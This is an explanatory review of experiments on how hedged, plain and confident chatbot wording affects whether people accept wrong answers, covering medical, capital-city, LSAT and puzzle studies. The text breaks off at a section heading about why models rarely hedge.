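# How expressed uncertainty in chatbot answers affects whether people accept errors

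## How researchers test whether people accept wrong chatbot answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write fluent replies. Many replies are correct, but a false one can read exactly like a true one. A person who asks about a drug or a point of law often cannot check the reply from memory, so its wording is one of the few clues they have. A chatbot can give the same answer as "It's X" or "I'm not sure, but it might be X." In recent years, researchers have run experiments to test whether this difference changes what people do when X is wrong.

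In the basic experiment, researchers choose a question that most participants cannot answer, such as what the capital of Mauritania is, because people who already know the answer will ignore the chatbot's tone. They show participants a chatbot answer that they have checked for correctness, randomly varying how sure it sounds and keeping the rest of the text the same. Then they record each participant's final answer. Because participants see the different wordings at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

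*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) followed this pattern with yes-or-no medical questions. One was whether the US Food and Drug Administration has approved spironolactone, a heart and blood-pressure drug, for treating acne. The chatbot wrongly said that it has.

### Where the wrong answers come from

A planted error is a wrong answer that experimenters knowingly show. Some researchers write these errors themselves. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) invented an assistant called Marvin that answers questions about capital cities. When Marvin had to be wrong, it named the country's largest city that is not the capital, such as Luganville instead of Port Vila for Vanuatu. Every error was therefore the same kind of mistake and sounded about equally plausible. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had the model GPT-4o produce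 both correct and incorrect advice on the same questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, so they could show each question with either kind of advice.

Other researchers select errors from real chatbot output. Kim and colleagues got the spironolactone answer from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which they queried in July 2023, keeping four questions that it got right and four that it got wrong. These errors are realistic, but each question appeared with only a right answer or only a wrong one, so a difference in how people treat right and wrong answers may partly be a difference between easy and hard questions.

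Researchers can also let participants use a live chatbot and count its errors afterwards. In a think-aloud study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first response was incorrect 13 times, and the participant's final answer matched it in 9 of those cases. This method is closest to ordinary use, but 13 cases are far too few to compare one wording with another, which is why researchers plant errors.

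In all three experiments with planted errors, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. That proportion gives researchers plenty of data on both right and wrong answers, but it does not match the error rate of any particular product. Bo and colleagues warn against treating their participants' performance as a measure of realistic teamwork between people and models.

### How the wording varies

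The versions of the spironolactone answer below illustrate the wordings that researchers compare. Participants saw longer versions of the plain answer and the two hedges. The other two rows are invented examples that follow the same pattern.

| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain answer (no marker of certainty or doubt) | "Yes, Spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug for treating acne." |
| First-person hedge (doubt in the chatbot's own voice) | "I'm not sure, but it seems like Spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug…" |
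| General hedge (doubt with no speaker) | "There is uncertainty, but it seems like Spironolactone is…" |
| Strengthener (wording that marks the answer as certain) | "I'm certain that the FDA has approved it." |
| Numeric confidence (a stated likelihood of being correct) | "Yes. Confidence: 90%." |

Zhou and colleagues use the linguists' term "weakener" for a hedge. Their paper also treats the match between how certain a chatbot sounds and how often it is right as a kind of calibration. Calibration is easiest to see with numbers. A chatbot is well calibrated if 80 of the 100 answers it labels "80%" are correct, but not if only 60 of the 100 answers it labels "I'm certain" are correct.

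### Answering after the chatbot, or before it as well

Researchers usually measure acceptance by agreement. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, defines agreement as "choosing the same answer as the chatbot". Agreement can show different things depending on when participants give their own answer.

In the medical experiment, participants gave their own answers only after reading the chatbot's reply. Some agreement is therefore coincidental, since a person guessing at random on a yes-or-no question will match the chatbot half the time. To estimate how much, Kim and colleagues put the same questions to a group with no chatbot, most of whom searched the internet instead. This group's answers matched the chatbot's 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% among people who saw plain answers. The difference of 22.5 percentage points is a fair estimate of the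 chatbot's influence on the group, but researchers can't tell which individual matches the chatbot caused. Comparisons between wordings are still sound, because coincidence should inflate agreement about equally in every group.

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by having participants choose between relying on the chatbot, Marvin, and looking the answer up later. In the scored rounds, relying earned a point if Marvin was right and lost one if it was wrong, while looking up scored zero. This choice shows reliance directly, whereas a participant's own answer could match Marvin's by coincidence. But participants never had to carry out the search, and saying they would check takes less effort than checking.

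Researchers can have people answer a question first, then see the chatbot's answer, then answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, not all of them about chatbots. They counted 20 that used such a sequence and 4 that showed the advice from the start (some studies did both). *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used the sequence. Participants answered and estimated the probability that they were right. One group then saw the model's answer, another saw the answer with the model's confidence in it, and a control group could revise their answers without seeing either. The control group is needed because people also change their answers without advice.

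When researchers record a participant's first answer, they can see whether that person switches to the chatbot's answer. If the two agreed from the start, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the chatbot, so *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement. Bo and colleagues did the same, which left them 87.1% of their LSAT cases. From these they computed the share of correct advice that people followed and the share of wrong advice that they resisted. Dividing the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice gives a ratio that equals 1 when people follow the chatbot equally often whether it is right or wrong.

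The two designs also differ in what they count as an accepted error. Suppose a participant's first answer is wrong, the chatbot gives the same wrong answer, and the participant keeps it. Raees and Papangelis describe an older view that counts this as overreliance and a newer one that doesn't, because the advice changed nothing. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, treats the distinction as ethically important because talking someone into a mistake is different from failing to prevent one. An experiment that doesn't record first answers can't separate the two cases, so its measure of overreliance has to include every accepted wrong answer, whatever the reason.

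Bo and colleagues defend asking participants to answer before they see the chatbot's advice. They argue that paid online participants have little stake in the task, so showing them the advice straight away can artificially inflate overreliance. That is plausible, but answering first is not always better. It makes everyone think before they read, and some people use a chatbot precisely to avoid doing so. It also assumes that people can form their own prediction about each case, an assumption that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes explicit. Hardly anyone has a view on the approval history of spironolactone, so a first answer would be a guess, and giving up a guess is weak evidence of trust. Kim and colleagues left out the first answer because they did not expect participants to be able to answer alone.

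### Why overall agreement has to be split

Whichever design researchers use, overall agreement counts acceptance of wrong answers together with acceptance of correct ones. Somebody who accepts a chatbot's false claim that the FDA has approved spironolactone for acne is overrelying, that is, accepting a wrong answer. In the same experiment, Copilot correctly said that simvastatin and Ambien are both drugs to take at night, and somebody who rejected that answer was underrelying. If hedges lower agreement by ten points, researchers can't tell from that figure alone how much of the drop came from people rejecting wrong answers and how much from people rejecting correct ones.

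In an LSAT experiment, Bo and colleagues tried highlighting words to which the model had given low probability, and separately tried withholding the final answer so that readers had to work it out from the explanation. Both methods made participants better at resisting wrong advice but also moved them away from correct advice, although the latter shift was too small to be statistically significant. An experimenter who measured only total agreement would have seen reliance fall and might have called it a success.

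Researchers report how often participants agree with the chatbot separately for right and wrong answers. On yes-or-no questions, these rates also give participants' accuracy, because anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" has answered correctly. This doesn't hold for the LSAT's five-option questions, where a participant can reject one wrong option and choose another wrong one.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on which answers are hedged. A chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. People accept 90% of plain answers and 60% of hedged ones, and only the hedge can help them tell right from wrong. If every answer is plain, they accept 18 errors and 72 correct answers. In a second case, the chatbot hedges 20 of the answers.

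| Where the 20 hedges fall | Accepted errors (of 20) | Accepted correct answers (of 80) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges at all | 18 | 72 | 90% |
| On the 20 wrong answers | 12 | 72 | 84% |
| Scattered at random | 16.8 | 67.2 | 84% |
| On 20 of the correct answers | 18 | 66 | 84% |

In the random row, on average 4 hedges fall on wrong answers and 16 on correct ones. People accept 90% of plain answers and 60% of hedged ones, so they accept 14.4 of the 16 plain wrong answers and 2.4 of the 4 hedged wrong answers, for a total of 16.8. They accept 57.6 of the 64 plain correct answers and 9.6 of the 16 hedged correct answers, for a total of 67.2.

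Each hedge reduces the number of accepted answers by 0.3 on average, whether the answer is correct or wrong. Twenty hedges therefore reduce it by 6, and overall agreement is 84% in all three hedged rows. Placing the hedges on wrong answers prevents 6 accepted errors without reducing acceptance of correct answers. Scattering them prevents only 1.2 accepted errors and leads people to reject 4.8 more correct answers, which is worthwhile only if accepting an error does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. Overall agreement doesn't show this difference, but the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the rate for wrong answers does, rising from 1 to 1.5 when the hedges are on wrong answers and staying at 1 when they are scattered.

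Even a well-calibrated chatbot may not show readers which answers to doubt. If it is right 80 times in 100 and attaches "80%" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the percentages don't help readers tell which 20 are wrong. Readers also need discrimination, meaning that the chatbot sounds less sure when it is wrong than when it is right.

A recent experiment comes close to acting out the toy example, though with moves in a puzzle instead of answers to questions. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded games in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI places one. Participants decided whether to accept the AI's move. Three of the five groups could not see the board but read a description of the piece that the AI had chosen, and these groups differed only in the hedges:

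| Hedges in the AI's messages | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Placed by the researchers on about half of the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| Placed wherever the model's own uncertainty passed a threshold | 50.2% | 60.1% |

The researchers could place hedges well only because they knew which moves were wrong, information no working chatbot has. The model's own uncertainty was a poor substitute. Its reported confidence was well calibrated on average across all recorded turns, at 55% against 53% of moves correct. But on the turns chosen for the experiment, that confidence separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. Hedges based on it were in effect placed at random, and they left participants worse at telling good moves from bad than no hedges at all. The gap between acceptance of correct moves and acceptance of wrong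 ones was 21.5 points without hedges, 10 with hedges based on the model's confidence, and 37.3 with well-placed hedges.

The results differ from the toy example in two ways. First, acceptance of correct moves fell by about 5 points in the second group, even though none of those moves carried a hedge. This may be noise between groups of about 42 people, or a partner who sometimes sounds doubtful may make people warier of everything it does. Second, the scattered hedges reduced acceptance of correct moves far more (18.5 points) than of wrong ones (6.9), whereas both rates fall equally in the toy example. Perhaps the descriptions had already exposed many of the wrong moves, leaving fewer for the hedges to make people reject. Poelitz and colleagues had participants judge recordings, so rejecting a move had no consequences for them, and only 36% of the moves were correct.

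## The case for having chatbots say they are unsure

People who can't check an answer from memory need a reason to check it elsewhere. The basic argument for having chatbots say when they are unsure is that a hedge gives people that reason, while a fluent answer without one does not. Kim and colleagues add practical points in favour of verbal hedges. Even experts often misread probabilities, whereas people tend to find verbal expressions of doubt intuitive. A phrase inside the answer is also harder to overlook than a warning on a product's welcome screen. Having the AI explain its answer, an obvious alternative, has often failed to reduce overreliance and has sometimes increased it.

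People might still not act on a hedge. They could dismiss it as politeness, or take it as a sign of a careful source and trust the answer more. Kim and colleagues' experiment with the spironolactone question is the main evidence that hedges make people accept fewer errors.

### Eight medical questions with hedges placed at random

In September 2023, Kim and colleagues recruited 404 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including a web search. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions. Half of Copilot's replies were wrong, so a participant who always agreed with the chatbot would have scored no better than one who guessed.

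The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups: 114 worked without a chatbot, 104 saw plain answers, 92 saw answers with first-person hedges, and 94 saw answers with general hedges. In the two hedge groups, only four of the eight answers had hedges, and the researchers chose those four at random. A hedge was therefore as likely to appear on a correct answer as on a wrong one, whereas a useful hedge should fall on errors. Random placement let the researchers compare how people treat answers with and without a hedge, and it didn't require them to assume that a chatbot can tell when it is wrong.

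Each hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer. The first-person versions began with "I'm not sure" or "I'm not certain" and went on with a phrase like "it seems to me" or "I would guess." The general versions began with "It's unclear," "It's not clear" or "There is uncertainty," always followed by "but it seems like." The rest of the answer, including its links to sources, stayed the same.

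Before they started, everyone in the three chatbot groups also read that such systems can sound convincing without being correct. Because even the plain group received this general warning, the experiment measures what a hedge on a particular answer adds to it.

### Fewer accepted errors

| Group | Agreement with the chatbot | Correct final answers | Correct final answers where the chatbot was wrong |
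|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No chatbot | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

Kim and colleagues pre-registered the analyses behind the first two columns of results, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collected any data. This stops researchers from picking whichever comparison looks good. Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges lowered agreement by 6.1 percentage points and raised accuracy by 8.9, and both differences were statistically significant. General hedges moved both figures in the same directions by about half as much, and neither change was significant. This is only weak evidence that general hedges have no effect, because the researchers chose group sizes to detect medium-sized effects, and a real effect of three or four points could easily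 go undetected in a group of 94.

The last column is exploratory. Kim and colleagues split the answers by whether the chatbot was right and reported estimates without significance tests. When the chatbot was wrong, people who saw only plain answers got 33.0% of the questions right, so they accepted 67% of its errors. Those who saw first-person hedges accepted 52.2%, and those who saw general hedges accepted 59.9%.

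These estimates are more reliable than the word "exploratory" suggests, because they nearly follow from the pre-registered ones. An accepted correct answer counts towards both agreement and accuracy, so the difference between the two depends only on the wrong answers. Since half of the answers were wrong and people could choose only "yes" or "no", the share of errors they accepted should equal agreement minus accuracy plus 50 points. For the three chatbot groups, that gives 67.0%, 52.0% and 59.7%, within 0.2 points of the exploratory estimates. This calculation can't replace a test, but the two significant results for first-person hedges, lower agreement and higher accuracy, both point to fewer accepted errors.

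On the questions that the chatbot got wrong, first-person hedges closed just under half of the gap between people with plain answers and people with no chatbot (14.8 of 31.7 points). That is a large effect for a few words at the start of an answer, especially as people had already read a general warning, but participants who saw these hedges still accepted more than half of the errors. Over all eight questions, people without a chatbot did slightly better than the first-person group, though the researchers did not test that difference. The chatbot was also wrong half the time, which makes going without one look better than it usually would.

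The yes-or-no format also favours hedging, because a participant who doubted the chatbot needed only to choose the other answer. If the question had been which drug to take, that participant would still have had to find the correct one.

### Whether "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear"

Kim and colleagues conclude that perspective matters and that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than general ones. Only first-person hedges differed significantly from plain answers, but that doesn't establish that the two kinds of hedge differ from each other, since one result can fall just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it. When the researchers compared the two hedge groups directly, they report no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, only in how willing participants were to depend on the system, which was lower with first-person hedges.

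The exploratory results complicate the claim further. Because only half of the answers in each hedge group carried a hedge, the researchers could also look separately at errors with and without one:

| Group | Correct final answers on wrong chatbot answers without a hedge | Correct final answers on wrong chatbot answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 33.0% | (no hedges shown) |
| First-person hedges | 43.6% | 52.0% |
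| General hedges | 32.8% | 48.0% |

In the general group, errors without a hedge misled people as often as they did in the plain group, and accuracy was 15.2 points higher on errors with a hedge. In the first-person group, people were 10.6 points more accurate than the plain group on errors without a hedge, and only another 8.4 points more accurate on errors with one. The first-person group was 10.8 points ahead of the general group on errors without a hedge and 4 points ahead on errors with one, so most of its advantage comes from answers that looked the same in both groups.

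The pre-registered figures for agreement, which combine right and wrong answers, show a similar pattern. A general hedge significantly lowered agreement with the answer that carried it, from 84.7% to 70.9%. A first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, but this drop was not significant. On these numbers, the general hedge is the better choice for making people doubt a particular answer, although the headline result suggests the opposite.

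Kim and colleagues tested hedged against unhedged answers within each group, and one group against the other overall, but did not test whether the effect of a hedge on its own answer depended on the wording. Each hedge group also gave only about 185 final answers to hedged errors and about as many to unhedged ones. If we treat all of these answers as independent, the standard error of the contrast (15.2 minus 8.4, or 6.8 points) is roughly 7 points, so the contrast could easily be chance. The 10.8-point difference on unhedged errors is about twice its standard error, which is more suggestive, but it is also the kind of difference that people find by looking through results after the fact.

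If the pattern is real, a general hedge marks one answer as doubtful, while a first-person hedge makes people warier of the chatbot as a whole. Participants' written explanations fit this reading. When Kim and colleagues asked them afterwards when and why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% of the general group (about 19 people against 7). The general group more often pointed to conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). People who blame the chatbot rather than the question have a reason to doubt its next answer too.

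The better wording would then depend on whether the chatbot hedges the answers it gets wrong. If it does, wording that makes readers wary of only the hedged answer is enough. Wording that also makes them wary of unhedged answers is better if the hedges miss the errors, because readers will then catch some of them anyway.

Noticing the hedge probably doesn't explain the difference, since about nine in ten people in each group said they had noticed the system expressing uncertainty. But the wordings differed in more than the pronoun. They placed the doubt either in the speaker ("I'm not sure") or in the evidence ("There is uncertainty"). Some first-person hedges also included "I would guess," which had no counterpart in the general set and may sound less sure than "it seems like." A cleaner test of the pronoun would compare "it seems to me" with "it seems" and keep everything else the same.

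### Slowing down and looking elsewhere

When researchers place hedges at random, people can't use them to work out which answers are wrong. If these hedges improve accuracy, it must be because people do something in response, such as thinking for longer or looking the answer up.

There is modest evidence that people spend longer on a question when the chatbot's answer includes a hedge. Participants spent 2.23 minutes on a question when the answer included a general hedge and 1.84 minutes when it didn't, a significant difference of about 23 seconds. They spent about 11 seconds longer when the hedge was in the first person, but that difference was not significant. Average time per question hardly differed among the three chatbot groups. People without a chatbot were faster than all three groups, at 1.57 minutes, although nearly all of them searched the web, so reading a chatbot's answer and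 deciding whether to believe it can take longer than searching.

Kim and colleagues measured outside searching mainly through participants' own reports. In the first-person group, people reported basing their final answer on their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. In the general group, the figures were 26.9% and 19.2%, and the difference was not significant. With either wording, people were significantly less likely to say they had based their final answer on the chatbot's. Thirteen participants wrote that the system's uncertainty had led them to search for themselves, and 11 wrote that it had led them to use the links in the answer.

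The click records don't support those 11, since neither group clicked the links significantly more often when the answer was hedged. More than half of the general group (50 of 94) never clicked a link, and 17 clicked one on every question, so clicking seems to have depended more on the person than on the wording. The researchers could not observe searches outside the experiment's own pages, so extra searching remains a plausible explanation for the gain in accuracy. But that explanation rests on people's own accounts, and the researchers did not test whether those who searched more accepted fewer errors.

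Searching would also explain why the medical experiment conflicts with the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, in which hedges that were in effect random made people worse at telling good moves from bad. In the medical experiment, the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong answers grew from 21.5 points with plain answers to 38 with first-person hedges. The puzzle participants could not see the board, so they had no way to follow up a doubt, while the medical participants could search the internet. Apparently, a randomly placed hedge can help people who are able to check the answer but harm those who aren't.

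It also matters what people think a hedge means. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question, perhaps because it had found conflicting sources or none. Ten attributed the hedge to the question's difficulty, and five thought it was meant to make them check the answer. All of these are good reasons to look further. A few participants gave explanations that are not good reasons, such as that the hedge was meant to make the system seem more human or to protect its makers from liability. If someone thinks a chatbot adds a disclaimer to every medical answer, the disclaimer gives them no reason to doubt a particular one.

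The popular explanations were wrong, because the hedges were placed at random. People checked because they assumed the hedges reflected something about the answer. With only eight questions and no feedback, they had little chance to find out otherwise. It is unclear whether they would have kept checking after a month of finding that the hedges meant nothing.

Showing uncertainty does not always lead people to check other sources. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared uncertainty displays at several levels of detail. Showing uncertainty for each token, the small pieces of text that make up an answer, increased agreement with the AI. Showing it for the relations within an answer made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. The paper's explanation is that people can use a structured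 display in place of independent checking. "I'm not sure" is much vaguer, which may help because the reader needs another source to settle the doubt.

### First-person hedges between people

Kim and colleagues took their two types of hedge from marketing research, where the first-person form had a different effect. Oba and Berger (2022), in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, ran six studies of hedged recommendations. In one, 111 people chose which of two articles to read, knowing that one would take longer for the same pay. A comment from a supposed earlier participant recommended the longer article. When the comment was "This will be a great article," 68% chose it, compared with 63% for "Looks to me like this will be a great article" and 44% for "Looks like…". The general hedge was significantly less persuasive than the plain statement and the first-person hedge was not, but the two hedges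 did not differ significantly from each other.

In a larger study with clearer results, Oba and Berger asked 400 people to imagine shopping for a product that someone had praised with either a first-person or a general hedge. Participants rated how good the product seemed and how likely they were to buy it on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.86 with "I'd argue" or "It feels to me like" and 4.38 with "Arguably" or "It feels like." They also rated the first-person speakers as more confident (5.43 against 4.49), which statistically accounted for the difference in persuasion. Oba and Berger argue that a speaker who says "I" or "me" is willing to stand behind the claim, so listeners infer that the speaker is fairly sure of it.

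Between people, "I" made a hedged claim more persuasive, but in the medical experiment the first-person group agreed with the chatbot less. These findings are compatible if "I" strengthens whatever message it accompanies. It would strengthen the recommendation in "I feel like this is an excellent choice" and the doubt in "I'm not sure." Kim and colleagues suggest something similar and warn that first-person expressions of confidence could therefore increase overreliance. Nobody in either project tested this explanation by attaching "I" to the doubt in one group and to the claim in another. Some of the medical hedges attached it to both, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems to me."

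How much doubt a hedge expresses probably matters more than whether it is in the first person. When Oba and Berger repeated the article experiment with different wordings, 63% of participants chose the longer article after "I believe this will be a great article," the same share as after the plain recommendation, but only 20% did after "I guess." Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with Marvin, the invented assistant. Participants relied on it 64% of the time after "I believe it's," 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's," and never after the impersonal "It's impossible to say with certainty, maybe." A chatbot that hedges with "I believe" may therefore give users almost no warning.

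Findings about human speakers may not carry over to chatbots. Oba and Berger had 456 people imagine a restaurant server recommending a dish. "I feel like" scored 0.84 points higher than "It feels like" on the seven-point scale when the server was experienced, but only 0.33 points higher when the server was new. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator*, a business-school magazine's account of the later journal version, reports that first-person hedges also had less effect when the speaker was a brand, but that brands can regain the advantage by speaking through human-like agents. A chatbot is a company's product that talks like a person, so its hedges could work like a person's or like a brand's. Their effect may also depend on whether the user regards the chatbot as an expert.

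### What later work adds on wording

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested the effect of the pronoun on its own. In the experiment, 2,165 people used a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system," in text alone or in text with speech. People rated the information as more accurate and less risky when the chatbot used "I," but only in one condition, so the result gives limited support to the idea that the first person strengthens a message. Kim and colleagues found no sign that first-person hedges made their system seem more human.

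*Do you trust the chatbot*, an article from Aalborg University, describes a study by three of its master's students that came closer to repeating the comparison of hedges. The students built a chatbot on ChatGPT and had 24 people ask it yes-or-no questions on subjects from music to physics. Its answers sounded either confident or doubtful, and used either "I" or "the system." A doubtful answer began "I think maybe…" or "The system may have found that…" Confident wording made the chatbot seem more competent. The choice between "I" and "the system" had less consistent effects. Some participants trusted doubtful answers more when they used "I," while others preferred the neutral phrasing.

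The students tested 24 people, too few to detect a difference as small as the one between Kim and colleagues' hedge groups. They were also mainly interested in trust, which can change independently of what people do with a wrong answer. The claim that "I'm not sure" prevents more accepted errors than "It's not clear" therefore still rests mostly on two groups of just over 90 people, whose overall agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly.

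## The case that plain answers are taken as certain ones

Zhou and colleagues questioned nine language models between June and November 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and found that the models almost never hedged unless the prompt asked them to. They argue that readers take plain answers as confident ones, not as neutral answers that make no claim about their own reliability. People rely on an answer with no marker of doubt about as often as on one that begins "I'm certain it's," so a chatbot that never hedges sounds sure even when it is wrong. Zhou and colleagues recommend that chatbots hedge unprompted and give plain answers only when they are confident.

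### Relying on an answer from its first words

In their first task for readers, 25 people in the United States each judged 106 questions about the capitals of obscure countries. Participants read the question and the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's…", but not the capital itself. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. The hedges and strengtheners came from the phrases that the nine models had generated most often. Participants received no points or feedback in this part of the study.

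| Opening of Marvin's reply | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| All strengtheners | 89.4% |
| All plain answers | 86.3% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| All hedges | 9.5% |

People relied on plain answers about as often as on answers with "I am sure it's," and 34 points more often than on answers with "I'm pretty sure it's." The second comparison matters more because "I'm pretty sure," taken literally, adds a claim of confidence to an answer that otherwise has none. The lower reliance makes sense if people assume that a plain answer is certain and take any comment short of full certainty to mean that the answer is less certain.

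The figures for single phrases are rough, because each rests on only about 25 choices. The published list includes "I am not confident, maybe it's" twice, once at 0% and once at 8%, while the same phrase with "I'm" reached 20%. These differences are presumably noise, but noise of this size can't produce the gap between 86.3% for plain answers and 9.5% for hedges.

That gap is probably much larger than it would be in ordinary use. Participants had almost nothing but the wording to judge by, and after a few dozen nearly identical questions they could easily have guessed that the researchers wanted them to react to it. Choosing to look the answer up also had no downside for them. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people read a full answer with links, adding a hedge lowered agreement by only 6 to 14 points.

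Mixing plain answers with hedged ones, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", could also have made the plain answers look more certain than they would alone. The medical experiment suggests that this contrast isn't the main explanation. Its plain group never saw a hedge, yet agreed with the chatbot about as often as the two hedge groups agreed with plain answers.

### Whether people hear confidence or just expect the machine to be right

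Zhou and colleagues inferred what participants thought from their behavior. Participants might have relied on plain answers because they sounded certain, or because they expected a computer to know capital cities and saw no reason to doubt it unless it hedged. Either explanation would produce high reliance on plain answers, leaving little room for strengtheners to increase it.

In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) asked people directly how confident an agent seemed. In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants watched an agent decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The agent never stated its confidence, so participants could judge only from the difficulty of the task, the agent's choice and its speed. They thought they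 were watching a person in some blocks and a robot in others, but the researchers generated both agents' accuracy and speed from the same earlier human data. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7.

A similar gap appeared when the researchers removed the picture of a robot and told participants only that the choices came from "a computer algorithm" (56.8 against 48.0). The gap was smaller (63.2 against 59.1) for general-knowledge questions about which of two countries has the larger population. These questions are closer to what people ask chatbots. There was no significant difference overall when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

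Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people see more confidence in machines because they expect machines to be more accurate. To test this, they had 57 people watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The two algorithms then performed equally well, but participants still rated the previously better one as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). Believing that a machine is more accurate can therefore make it seem more confident, even when it performs no better.

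The same bias shows up in behaviour. In another of the experiments, 52 people made their own choice about the striped pattern and then saw advice from either a person or an equally accurate algorithm. When the advice contradicted their choice, they switched more often if it came from the algorithm.

These findings partly support Zhou and colleagues. People still read confidence into an answer that has no words about certainty, and usually more if they think a machine gave it. But an average of 63 out of 100 is well short of certain, and the difference between machine and person on general knowledge was only four points. The agents in these experiments only picked an option, whereas a chatbot writes fluent paragraphs, which may make it seem more confident. Participants also took fast choices as a sign of confidence, and chatbots tend to reply fast.

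Both explanations are probably partly true. Which one applies makes no difference to someone who accepts an error stated without hedging, but it matters more for the remedy. If people accept plain answers because they overestimate the chatbot, telling them how accurate it is should help, as Colombatto and Fleming suggest. The general warning in the medical experiment was a vaguer version of this, and it had little effect.

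### Fifty rounds with feedback

People who use a chatbot for weeks have a chance to learn how well its wording indicates whether it is right. Zhou and colleagues approximated this with three games of 50 rounds, recruiting 25 new people for each game. In every round, participants saw a question and the full answer from the chatbot, Marvin, decided whether to rely on it, and then learned the result. Relying on Marvin won or lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero.

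In the calibrated game, every correct answer had a strengthener and every wrong one had a hedge. In the other two games, five of the first 20 answers broke this pattern, and the last 30 followed it.

| Game | Answers that broke the pattern | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 5 wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 5 correct answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

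In the calibrated game, people made good decisions 97% of the time over 50 rounds. They relied on 94% of answers with strengtheners at first and 99% after 20 rounds, while their reliance on hedged answers fell from 7% to about 1%. They couldn't have done this well from their own knowledge of obscure capitals, so people can evidently make very good use of a chatbot's wording if it matches how accurate the answers are.

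In the overconfident game, participants relied on the confident wrong answers 73% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe them as overreliant because, in the first 20 rounds, they relied on 81% of all confidently worded answers ("strengtheners"), when only 66% of those were correct. But for somebody with only the wording to go on, relying on every strengthener was the best policy. About ten were correct and five were wrong, so relying on them all would have earned about ten points and lost five, while looking them all up would have earned nothing. Relying on a random 66% would also have scored worse. The 73% therefore shows how often an overconfident chatbot can mislead people who are behaving sensibly.

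More surprisingly, people made good decisions only 86% of the time in the 30 rounds after the overconfident errors stopped, even though the wording was then a perfect guide to which answers to rely on. Some of their mistakes came from relying on hedged answers, which they did 9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 3% in their "control setting." That figure probably comes from the calibrated game, because people relied on 9.5% of hedged answers in the earlier task without feedback. With so few people in each game, the six-point difference could be chance.

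Most of the later mistakes must have been rejections of correct answers. If half of the answers in the last 30 rounds were correct, as the design implies, and people relied on 9% of the hedged ones, then an overall score of 86% means they relied on only about 81% of the correct, confident answers. In the calibrated game they relied on 99% of these. So five confident errors seem to have led people to reject nearly one in five correct answers. The harm during the first 20 rounds was overreliance, but by this estimate the lasting harm was mainly underreliance.

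Participants in the underconfident game did worse than the overconfident group at first but recovered completely. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people can correct their picture of an underconfident chatbot but struggle to do so with an overconfident one. The scoring could also explain the difference. In both games, the best rule for the last 30 rounds was to rely on strengtheners and look up hedged answers. Someone who followed this rule from the start of the underconfident game would have missed five points they could have won, but lost none. In the overconfident game, they would have lost five points, which gave people a reason to abandon the rule. Outside the laboratory, looking things up takes time, and a chatbot that hedges on correct answers might also do lasting damage if each needless search were penalized.

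Thirty further rounds are also weak evidence for calling these effects long-term, as Zhou and colleagues do. They excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying, but in the overconfident game this may also have removed some of the people the errors misled most. The true figure could therefore be lower than 86%.

A more important gap for the argument about plain answers is that the games, as Zhou and colleagues describe them, used only strengtheners and hedges. The conclusion that plain errors do the same lasting damage assumes that people hold a plain error against the chatbot as much as one that began with "I'm sure." In the first task, people relied on the two kinds of answer about equally, but the task gave no feedback, so it didn't measure how people react once they learn an answer was wrong. They may be more forgiving of a chatbot that never said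 it was sure.

### Why the models so rarely hedged

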